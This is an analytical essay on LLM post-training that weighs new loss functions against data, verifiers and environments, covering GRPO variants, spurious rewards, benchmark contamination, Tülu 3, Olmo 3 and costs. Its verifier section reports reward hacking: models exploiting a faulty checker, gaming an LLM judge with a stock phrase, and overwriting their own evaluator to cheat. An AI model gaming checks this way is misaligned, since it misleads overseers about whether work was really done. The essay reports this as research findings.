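They began with a recipe close to GRPO with DAPO's clipping and changed one part at a time. Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO or CISPO raised the ceiling substantially. The three ways of normalizing advantages, including Dr. GRPO's, gave similar results. One program generates the answers and another trains the model, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This error directly affects the ratio $\rho$. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision (32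 bits) reduced the error and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This was one of the largest effects in the study, and it came from infrastructure work rather than algorithm or data work.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, hardly any of the changes affected the ceiling. With DAPO's loss, the model reached about the same level but learned more slowly ($B$ was 1.77 instead of 2.01). Removing the precision fix also made little difference.

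One explanation is that CISPO and the precision fix protect against the same numerical errors, so a recipe with one doesn't need the other. An experiment that removes one choice at a time can't detect such redundancy. The explanation fits the team's observation that the fix brings large gains with losses like those of GRPO and DAPO. But the fix also helped a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, that used CISPO, so the overlap is probably partial.

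The ceilings are extrapolations. The first round of runs lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500, and the starting recipe became unstable at about 3,500. The team puts the margin of error at 0.02, but that estimate comes from three runs of the final, stable recipe and may be too small for the others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only far beyond the compute that most teams can afford, and that extrapolations in maths are highly reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit. ScaleRL's most impressive prediction is within that range. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely matched the result at 100,000.

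### When the benchmark is the problem

AIME, a popular test for reasoning models, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how unstable such scores are. AIME 2024 scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that many teams start from, had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten evaluation seeds. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's sampling is, changed scores by up to 15 points.

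They then re-evaluated published models under the same conditions. The three Open-RS models, trained from R1-Distill with reinforcement learning, had been reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the re-evaluation, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for R1-Distill. DeepScaleR did improve on R1-Distill, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, about 8 points higher on each. With ten seeds per model, the standard error of its lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 points. That covers only the randomness in sampling the models' answers, since every run uses the same 30 problems.

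Reinforcement learning brought clearer gains when it started from base models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and three models trained from it with different recipes scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Each recipe added at least 12 points, and their scores differed by less than 3.

### Random rewards and remembered problems

Even gains of this size can be misleading. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), again including Lambert, trained models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. In the paper's conference version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families didn't benefit in the same way.

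Random rewards average out, so without clipping the expected update would be zero. But clipping restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. A token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6% before the clip stops the update, whereas one at 90% would have to exceed 100% to reach the limit, so the clip never stops its rise. Training therefore tends to reinforce what the model already does often, which raises the score if the model's usual way of solving problems works well.

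Part of the gain may come from an artificially low starting score. The same researchers report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a meaningless prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores.

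A more worrying possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out. It completed 20% of AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025.

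Wu and colleagues next generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that contamination explains the success of random rewards. The evidence that Qwen memorized MATH-500 is strong, but the arithmetic test is weaker evidence that this is why random rewards work. Long calculations with random numbers need different skills from competition problems, so random rewards might strengthen a habit that helps on MATH-500 but not on arithmetic.

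Later work suggests that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. They also found that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident in its answers, but that this isn't enough to improve them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an ordinary maths instruction came before the random tokens, so the prompt can bring out useful behavior that random updates then reinforce.

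A large gain for Qwen on MATH-500 is poor evidence for a new algorithm unless the paper also reports a random-reward control or results on an uncontaminated benchmark. This problem affects much of the evidence on GRPO variants, including studies that find little difference between them. *Tricks or Traps?*, *TTVS* and *TIER* all use Qwen3, and *JustRL* uses R1-Distill, which comes from Qwen2.5-Math. Two algorithms may score alike because both bring out the same knowledge from pretraining.

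### Choosing problems

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its answers get the same reward. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$, this happens in a group of eight answers with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is less than 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% when $p$ is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. Problems therefore become less useful as the model improves, and a dataset that suits one model may be too easy or too hard for another.

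Khatri and colleagues tried permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. This raised the performance ceiling in their first round of experiments, but removing this step from the full ScaleRL recipe had little effect on it. They list the order and selection of problems among the choices that mainly affect speed. *JustRL* used no difficulty filter, although He and colleagues estimate that about half of the problems gave no signal. Filtering saves compute, but there is less evidence that it improves the final model.

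The largest effect of data in these studies comes from ordinary SFT. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024. OpenThinker, the same model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 30.5%, and its successor OpenThinker2 scored 53.0%. The best model trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5 7B's base version scored 19.7%. The loss used in SFT is as old as language modeling, but R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning using GRPO, so some of the credit for OpenThinker's data belongs to GRPO.

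### Building verifiers and environments

A verifier labels the model's answers as right or wrong, so building one is closer to data work than to algorithm work. Accurate verifiers are hard to build. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, often with an unexpected format or notation. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but still correct answers.

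If these errors are random, they mostly slow training down. With a false positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false negative rate $\rho^-$, the useful part of the reward shrinks by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

In one experiment, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions ($J = 0.2$) lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Qwen is also the family that improves with random rewards, so its tolerance of bad labels may not carry over to other models.

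Errors that a model can learn to exploit do far more damage. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another team used a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. The differences between GRPO variants in the comparisons above are all much smaller than these effects.

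Better verifiers don't always produce better models, though. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which repairing false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5, and another in which faulty code tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left held-out accuracy almost unchanged. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding a penalty for long answers lowered their model's AIME 2024 score from 55% to 50%, and also adding a more forgiving verifier lowered it further, to 45%. They didn't test the verifier without the penalty, so the verifier might do less harm on its own.

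For agents, which act over many steps, developers also have to build environments. These include the files, tools and tests that the model works with, and they have more places for errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In an experiment where a model could overwrite its own evaluator, it learned to cheat 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the tasks.

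How an environment scores answers also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) kept plain GRPO and varied only the reward for agents that look up answers. Giving partial credit for overlapping words worked better than requiring a strict match for a 0.8-billion-parameter model, as it had for a 7-billion-parameter model in an earlier study. In a third study, partial credit did worse because the model stopped giving final answers. Adding a penalty reversed that result. These experiments show how much a flawed environment or reward can hurt performance, but they don't measure the gain from building more environments or more varied ones.

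### Where the choice of algorithm matters

GRPO, GSPO and CISPO differ largely in how they treat $\rho$, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the model trains only on answers it has just written, $\rho$ is 1 and the clip never takes effect. GRPO and GSPO are then equivalent (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The base models in *Tricks or Traps?* had a clipping rate of only about 0.3%, which helps explain why the clip limit mattered so little for them.

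Large training runs can't easily stay that close to on-policy. In most of the ScaleRL experiments, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated answers while the other 16 trained the model, and training could run up to eight updates ahead of the generators. Waiting for fresh answers would have left GPUs idle. Old answers and rounding errors both push $\rho$ away from 1, so a loss that tolerates these shifts can prevent a collapse or save a good deal of tuning. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO partly because it was much less sensitive than DAPO to its clipping setting. Small academic experiments that stay nearly on-policy will tend not to show this advantage.

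In stable, well-tuned runs, GRPO variants usually end within a few points of each other in final accuracy, so the pattern from preference learning holds there. It holds less well for the stability of long runs and the compute they need. The evidence for the other half of the pattern, that data matter more, is also less direct here. ScaleRL's comparisons of losses all used the same maths problems, and most of the verifier studies compare a good reward with a broken one. Liu and colleagues varied both the formula and the difficulty of the problems, and found that the best formula depended on the data.

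## Where do model developers put their effort?

Developers' accounts of how they built their models are mostly about data, although new losses probably outnumber new datasets in the published research on preference learning. In a 2024 post on Interconnects, Lambert compared recent reports from Meta, Nvidia and Apple. Most of Meta's report on Llama 3.1 covers the details of data curation, and Apple's describes data quality as "the key to model success". All three companies alternated between training a model and using models to produce better data. Meta did six rounds of preference learning for Llama 3.1, and Nvidia did four for its Nemotron model.

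Each round of Meta's post-training consisted of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. A member of the Llama 3 team said this loop did best in Meta's tests. It was also simple enough that separate groups could work on skills such as coding and maths, then put their data through the same loop. Lambert warns against reading too much into such choices, because young teams tend to pick simple algorithms, and still expects PPO-style methods to have a higher performance ceiling.

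These companies did algorithm work too. Nvidia used a version of DPO weighted by reward model scores, and Apple used its own reinforcement learning algorithm and a modified reward model loss. The length of a report is also a poor guide to effort, because a data recipe can take many pages to describe while a loss fits in one equation.

### The cost of post-training Llama

Spending is a more direct measure of effort, but Meta hasn't published a post-training budget. Lambert offers rough estimates in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*:

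| Model | Estimated cost of post-training | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (early 2023) | far below $1 million | SFT only |
| Llama 2 (mid-2023) | $10–20 million | 1.4 million preference pairs, SFT, reinforcement learning, safety work |
| Llama 3.1 (mid-2024) | over $50 million | similar preference data, a team of about 200, larger models |

Lambert calls these figures guesses, based mainly on headcount and the cost of data, with compute adding to the totals. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at about $5 to $20, so 1.4 million labels would cost $7 million to $28 million. The labels alone could account for the whole estimate for Llama 2. In the 2024 post, Lambert had used the Llama 2 figures and rumors to estimate that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data alone. The other post uses the same range for all of Llama 2's post-training, which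 gives some idea of how rough the estimate is.

The $50 million estimate for Llama 3.1 looks like a minimum. If preference data took $10 million to $20 million of it, that would leave only $150,000 to $200,000 for each of the 200 people, before any compute. Lambert says the true cost could be much higher. The estimate also doesn't show how many of those people worked on data, algorithms, evaluation or infrastructure. It suggests that human data was a large expense, but doesn't establish that it was the largest.

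### What the Tülu 3 team tested and kept

Open recipes show more clearly how a team divides its effort, because they include failed experiments. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, then preference learning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

For SFT, they built a separate data mixture for each skill to see how high its benchmark scores could go, then combined the mixtures and kept adjusting the result. Their final mixture gave an 8B model an average score of 60.1, compared with 48.3 for the mixture from Tülu 2. They then removed one type of data at a time:

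| SFT data | Average | Benchmark most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | – |
| Without WildChat (real users' conversations) | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2, from 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | IFEval, from 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | GSM8K, from 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | Safety, from 93.1 to 74.7 |

To make the persona data, the team asked language models to write prompts from the viewpoints of many invented people. IFEval tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Removing any one of the four datasets lowered the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points, while five runs on the full mixture with different seeds differed by only 0.3, so the effects are real. When the persona, maths or safety data was removed, most of the drop came from the skills that data targeted, so the average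 depends heavily on which skills the benchmarks cover. Removing WildChat, by contrast, caused small drops on most benchmarks.

To choose an algorithm for preference learning, the team trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback:

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8–52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5–55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8–57.3 |

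Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, so the team adopted it. But it got the most tuning, and its six scores span 10.5 points, more than twice the 4.4-point range of the four algorithms' best scores. Its best run used one pass through the data, while ordinary DPO's only run used three. Among runs with three passes, length-normalised DPO led by 0.9 points. The experiment was a sensible way to pick a working recipe quickly, but it is weak evidence about how the losses compare.

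Lambert and colleagues put more work into the preference data. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers. Their best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points with the 8B model and by 3.3 with the 70B model. Many other ideas made little difference or failed:

- Switching between five judge models changed the average by at most 0.7 points.
- Making 383,000 pairs from UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts worked no better than making one pair per prompt.
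- New preference pairs for maths and code didn't improve maths or code.
- Keeping only the pairs whose chosen response passed an automatic check of its instructions left about 26,000 of 66,000. Adding these raised IFEval by one point and slightly lowered the average.

Some data work fails too, but comparisons of popular public datasets leave out most of these failures because few teams publish a dataset that didn't help.

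The choice of data also depended on tuning. For the 70B model, the team compared its final preference mixture with an earlier one at two learning rates. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the earlier mixture scored higher, 72.7 to 71.1. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, the final mixture scored higher, 74.4 to 71.2, so the team would have rejected its best mixture if it had tested only the higher rate.

Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO again, using the same preference data and prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. They hadn't tuned the reward model and thought more effort might improve PPO. But PPO needed about 14 times as much machine time, which would have allowed far fewer experiments with data, so they kept DPO for preference training.

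Tülu 3 used PPO with verifiable rewards for its final training stage, which raised the 8B model's average score only from 64.4 to 64.8 and the 70B model's from 75.9 to 76.0. Two months later, DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning ability came largely from training with the same kind of reward. A method that adds little in one recipe can add much more with longer training and a different starting model.

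One of the team's problems was a gap between SFT models trained with their own code and models trained elsewhere. They traced most of it to the way a popular software library averaged the loss. Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 900. If the software processes them together, every token has a weight of 1/1,000. If it processes them separately to save memory and then averages the two losses, each token has a weight of 1/200 in the short response and 1/1,800 in the long one. A setting meant only to save memory therefore made some tokens count nine times as much as others. The team fixed this by summing the token losses instead of averaging them.

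### Rebuilding the preference data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute's next major recipe was for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes new datasets for every stage of training, including preference data based on delta learning.

*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes the method the Olmo 3 team settled on for building preference pairs. In Tülu 3, the rejected response was chosen at random from those rated below the best. For Olmo 3, the team made sure that weak models were among those answering each prompt, and always used the worst response as the rejected one. The team also added pairs that needed no judge, in which a stronger model's response automatically counted as better than a weaker model's.

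An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose four strong models answer a prompt and a judge rates the answers 4.6, 4.4, 4.3 and 4.1 out of 5. If the top answer is paired with one of the other three at random, the average gap is 0.33. If a weak model also answers and scores 2.5, pairing the top answer with the worst one gives a gap of 2.1. In the original delta learning experiments, results kept improving until the average gap reached about 0.55. So as the models in the pool improve, a recipe like Tülu 3's could produce pairs that are less useful for training, even though every answer in them is better.

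Geng and Lambert present this as a way to fix DPO, and it changes only the data. They add that the team behind SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar design. Ettinger and colleagues report that the new preference data improved reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

Later studies have found weaknesses in this kind of data. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on pairs from two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, worked less well than hoped. A model trained on pairs from only two sources can learn to tell their styles apart instead of learning what makes a response better. Olmo 3's mixture of judged and unjudged pairs may reduce this risk. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs with neutral content can still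 pass on a habit of agreeing with the user. Its experiments include training on Olmo 3's preference data.

### Problems that papers had not studied

Moving delta learning from a paper into a released model exposed several problems that Geng and Lambert say researchers hadn't studied. For example, the model sometimes said its name was ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, a natural result of training on other models' responses. An average of maths and knowledge benchmarks wouldn't reveal this. The Tülu 3 team had tried to prevent it by deleting responses that mentioned models or their developers and writing answers to 24 prompts by hand.

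Another problem was that the model did better on tests of hallucination but seemed to hallucinate more in conversation. Geng and Lambert attribute this to length bias. If chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones, DPO trains the model to write more, and a longer answer has more room for false claims. To encourage concise answers from Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths of responses in its preference data. SimPO and length-normalised DPO address a similar problem by changing the loss.

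Geng and Lambert also found the effects of mixing prompts baffling. There had already been odd results in Tülu 3, where prompts the model hadn't seen during SFT worked slightly better for preference learning than prompts it had seen. With WildChat, however, using only seen prompts worked better than combining seen and unseen ones. The final mixture for the 8B model left out the unseen WildChat prompts, while the 70B mixture included them. A rule about prompts that works for one mixture or model size may therefore not work for another.

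Papers usually treat preference learning as a separate experiment that starts from a fixed model, but in a company or a large open project, other people are improving the SFT data at the same time. Geng and Lambert describe a case where one SFT model scored lower than another but ended up much better after DPO, so choosing the higher-scoring SFT model would have led to a worse final model. According to Lambert's 2024 post on Interconnects, Apple noticed the same thing and selected SFT models partly by having a reward model pick the best of several samples. This gave some indication of how much reinforcement learning could still improve each model.

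Large training runs introduce faults unrelated to data or loss functions. When Olmo 3's training loss behaved abnormally, the fix involved settings for communication between GPUs and for dividing the model among them. Ettinger and colleagues' infrastructure work also made reinforcement learning four times as fast, which let them do much more training on the same hardware. They later extended the training to produce the stronger Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

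Training and evaluating the first 32B Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, including repeated runs to find good settings. But the team was applying a recipe it had already developed, so the nine days don't include most of the research into data and algorithms.

### What developers pay for human data

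The largest developers buy much of their human data from outside companies. One of these, Mercor, recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade material for AI training. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, July 2026) summarizes a report by The Information on Mercor's finances. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from model developers. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors who do the work.

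This is only part of the market, since Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, but some of Mercor's revenue comes from evaluating models rather than training them. Demand seems to be growing. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argued in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that better models need more specialized human knowledge. Foody has an obvious interest in saying so, but the company also plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

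Expert labor is expensive. In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to compare two answers, one preference label costs $100, at least five times Lambert's figure for human labels.

Developers also pay for environments in which models can practice tasks. Mercor moved into this business in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments for reinforcement learning. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) notes that Mercor's chief executive had backed Deeptune, so the purchase is weak evidence of demand. It also doesn't show how much developers spend on environments.

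Compute costs far more than this kind of labor. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, reports that the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). As a rough comparison, Mercor's revenue from all model developers in the same six months was about $560 million. Even if all of that revenue had come from Anthropic, it would have been about 6% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure.

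The gap may grow. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers. By November, its compute commitments had reached $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Compute spending doesn't measure algorithm work, though. Developers use compute for pretraining and for serving customers, and in post-training they use it to generate, grade and filter data as well as to update the model. Compute spending therefore includes some of the cost of data.

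### Spending and importance

Developers have to pay for each new human label but can use a published loss for free. A large data budget may therefore reflect the price of labels more than their value. Lambert estimates that a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent, so 1.4 million of them would cost under $14,000. Switching from people to AI would cut the cost at least 500-fold without making the labels any less important to the result.

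Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million, even though the team bought no human data. Geng and colleagues report that rating the preference data with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or at most 1% of that total. Yet the team's experiments show that the choice of preference data mattered a good deal.

Outsiders also see very little of what the leading developers do. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that developers had not released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena. The best public evidence isn't very independent, since Lambert wrote both Interconnects posts and worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

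Even complete budgets wouldn't show where the next researcher should work, because a sensible developer keeps buying data until another dollar would do more good elsewhere. If it judges this correctly, its last dollar on data is worth about as much as its last dollar on algorithms, however different the totals are.

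## Why does a new loss earn more credit than a better dataset?

Most published research on preference learning proposes new losses, while developers spend heavily on data. A common explanation is that researchers get more credit for a loss than for a dataset. Nobody seems to have tested this in post-training, for example by comparing the citations or job offers that follow each kind of paper. The evidence on credit is older and concerns models and data in general. Losses could also be more common because they cost less, spread more easily, or suit people who can't get good data.

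### Prestige and neglect

In 2020, a team at Google Research interviewed 53 people who build AI for purposes such as cancer detection, landslide detection and credit assessment. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants saw models as the route to prestige. New models led to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and brought little reward. The title quotes a participant who worked on healthcare in India.

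Neglecting data can cause what Sambasivan and colleagues call a "data cascade," a series of problems that starts with poor data and grows worse downstream. Of the people they interviewed, 92% had been through at least one. In one example, developers used clean images to train models to detect eye disease, and the models failed on real images with small specks of dust. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, which makes it hard to reward anyone for preventing them.

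Seventeen participants also described cascades caused by conflicting rewards among developers, subject experts and the people who collected the data. A start-up founder in India recalled a health worker who lost the motivation to collect good data because it made no difference to a salary of 3,000 rupees a month. Eight of the 14 participants in Africa described such cascades, compared with two of the 16 in the United States.

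These interviews are good evidence that many practitioners feel data work goes unrewarded, but they are weaker evidence about post-training research. The 92% figure measures data problems rather than lack of credit, and only nine participants worked in universities. Preference data are also easier to test than data for wildlife conservation or cancer screening. A team can train on a new preference dataset and get benchmark scores within a day or so, which should make a good dataset easier to recognize.

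*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart et al., 2021) argues that datasets are infrastructure, which people take for granted until it breaks. The paper describes a vicious circle that starts when a dataset becomes a standard benchmark. Researchers then treat the dataset as fixed and compete over algorithms, so they carefully explain how the algorithms differ but hardly document the dataset. The sparse documentation makes the work behind the dataset even easier to overlook. The paper also says that papers solely about datasets rarely get into the top conferences.

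Much of this fits UltraFeedback, which many loss papers treat as a fixed training set. But Hutchinson and colleagues present no new measurements, and they also worked at Google, so their account isn't fully independent of the interviews. Their argument also applies to infrastructure other than data. The precision fix in the ScaleRL experiments had one of that study's largest effects, but it has no catchy name like CISPO or DAPO.

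### What reviewers count as new

Conference reviewers judge novelty in different ways. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) analyzes reviews of 182 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Some reviewers looked for a new method. Others judged the system as a whole and adjusted their expectations to the maturity of the field. The sample favored papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length, so it doesn't show how common each approach is.

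A team that builds better preference pairs and trains on them with ordinary DPO has little to offer a reviewer who wants a new method. Adding a term to DPO at least gives a team a new formula to present, though that doesn't guarantee credit. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes tools for choosing research ideas, based partly on lessons from machine learning conference decisions. One lesson is that reviewers see a result as incremental if it only matches the baseline and the algorithm has hardly changed. That lesson concerns theoretical guarantees, but a DPO variant that only matches DPO's performance should face the same objection. Its inventors can avoid the objection by tuning their loss more carefully than the DPO baseline and reporting a gain.

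It is hard to tell from reviewers' novelty scores whether reviewers prefer new losses to better datasets. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) reports that these scores are highly confounded with a paper's quality, so if loss papers got higher novelty scores than dataset papers, reviewers might just have thought the loss papers were better.

Language models aren't a reliable substitute for reviewers either. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) had six models classify ideas from ICLR 2026 submissions as novel or not, using submissions whose reviewers agreed about their originality. The standard instructions warned the models not to credit trivial or incremental contributions, a warning anyone would want when sorting useful losses from minor variations. On a 100-point accuracy measure, removing the warning raised GPT-5.4's score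 from 66.6 to 76.6 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9.

None of these studies compares papers that propose losses with papers that propose datasets, so it is plausible but unproven that reviewers prefer losses. Researchers could test this by taking papers that contribute both and recording which contribution the reviewers praise.

Other recent papers call for data to get more recognition. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) notes that most publication systems lack a comprehensive policy to encourage authors to publish their data, and that authors often don't realize their data are worth publishing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), a position paper, argues about money rather than prestige.

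### The price of a loss and the price of a label

Even if everyone valued losses and datasets equally, researchers would produce more losses than datasets if losses cost less to develop. Li used about 235 GPU-hours for about 240 training runs, which at $3 an hour comes to about $705, or roughly $3 a run.

Human labels cost much more than AI labels. Lambert's textbook puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. His estimate in the Interconnects post on post-training costs was $5 to $20. A judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. *The Economics of Alignment*, a post on a personal blog, gives a lower price of $0.67 for a human label, citing Lee et al. (2024).

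The table compares these prices with the computing costs of three studies. All three costs are calculated at Li's rate of $3 per GPU-hour, although the hardware and actual prices will have differed.

| Item | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Li's runs | 235 GPU-hours at $3 | $705 |
| 100,000 AI labels | under $0.01 each | under $1,000 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of losses | about 15,600 GPU-hours at $3 | about $47,000 |
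| 100,000 human labels, low estimate | $0.67 each | $67,000 |
| 100,000 human labels, Lambert's prices | $1 to $10 each | $100,000 to $1 million |
| The ScaleRL study | over 400,000 GPU-hours at $3 | over $1.2 million |

Li's whole study cost $705, less than 1% of the price of 100,000 human labels at $1 each. The same money would buy 705 labels at that price, or about 70 at $10 each.

The comparison makes algorithm work look less expensive than it is, though, because Li tested losses other people had invented, used small models and didn't count wages. Proposing a loss is cheap, but testing it thoroughly, on the scale of the other two studies in the table, can cost as much as a large set of human labels.

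Data work can also cost less than the figure of 100,000 labels suggests. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference has fewer than 7,000 training pairs, which were enough to train an excellent reward model. At one label per pair, a dataset of that size would cost $7,000 to $70,000, or several times that with several annotators per pair. And 100,000 AI labels cost about as much as Li's experiments. So price is a good explanation of why academics avoid human labels, but a poor explanation of why they would avoid all data work.

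### Shared data and easy reuse

UltraFeedback made loss papers even cheaper, because anyone can download it and later teams paid nothing for their labels. According to Lambert, it "kickstarted the DPO revolution". A team with a new loss can reuse the data, training script and benchmarks and change a few lines of code, while a team with a new dataset can reuse the script and benchmarks but has to make the data.

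Hutchinson and colleagues describe a "comedy of the commons" in which a benchmark dataset becomes more valuable as more people use it, because each new result can be compared with the earlier ones. This gives researchers a reason to keep using a popular dataset even after a better one appears. So although a successful dataset can earn its makers a great deal of credit, the makers of the next one struggle to attract users.

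A new loss is easier to describe than a better dataset. SimPO's loss fits on one line and has two main hyperparameters, and adding an algorithm to Li's framework requires only a new loss function. A full description of a preference dataset has to cover where the prompts came from, which models answered them, how the judge rated the answers and what the team threw away.

Some of the skill in making datasets is also hard to write down, so other researchers can't easily cite or reuse it. In *The Grind for Good Data*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 machine learning practitioners from 13 organizations and asked each to lay out the steps for building a dataset. No two strategies were the same, but participants agreed that they had to revise the data repeatedly and check them by hand, and that they relied on tacit knowledge gained through experience. Cha and colleagues also cite a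 study of 16 practitioners who spent over half their time preparing data and did about 80% of those tasks manually.

This explanation is weaker for AI-labeled preference data. The practitioners worked on problems such as reading medical documents and finding defects in phones, where people had to label the examples. Delta learning's only labeling rule is to prefer the larger model's answer, which is as easy to describe as a loss. A finished dataset can also be as easy to use as a loss, since trying a different preference dataset in the same format means changing one name in a training script.

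### Newcomers, contracts and secrecy

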